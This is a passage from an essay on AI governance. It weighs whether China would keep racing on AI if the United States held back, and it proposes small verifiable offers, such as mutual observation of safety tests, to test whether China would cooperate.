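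The evidence is much thinner for the other meaning, that China would keep racing even if the United States verifiably held back. A trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma look the same while everyone is racing, so we can't tell from China's behaviour so far which one applies. In September Guo criticised fearmongering and confrontation, but he didn't say how China would answer an offer of mutual limits. There is no public record of the United States making such an offer, and Trump has said he doesn't want to slow down.

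Chinese officials could make the same argument about America and quote an American president to support it. If each government assumes the other's refusal is final, neither will find out whether it is.

The hopeful view could also be wrong. Xi can call for human control without committing China to it, and a secret programme would be very attractive if the winner could dominate the loser. A reasonable developer might put the chance that China would keep a verified agreement anywhere from quite low to better than even, and should state its estimate.

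American developers may have time to spare even if China would never stop. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that the risk of China overtaking is manageable. With a nine-month lead, the American developers could together spend four months on safety and still be ahead, as long as China didn't speed up in response. Even if China refused to stop, it might still agree to ban help with biological weapons or to report incidents, and it has already agreed to talk about incidents.

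Small offers would provide better evidence of whether China would cooperate than more speeches would. The United States could propose that each side let the other's experts watch the safety tests of one released model, or that both announce any training run above a certain size. China might refuse, accept and then stall, or comply. Developers in both countries can help by telling their governments which of these offers they could carry out without exposing their secrets. A developer that tells lawmakers China won't stop should be able to name an offer that China has turned down.
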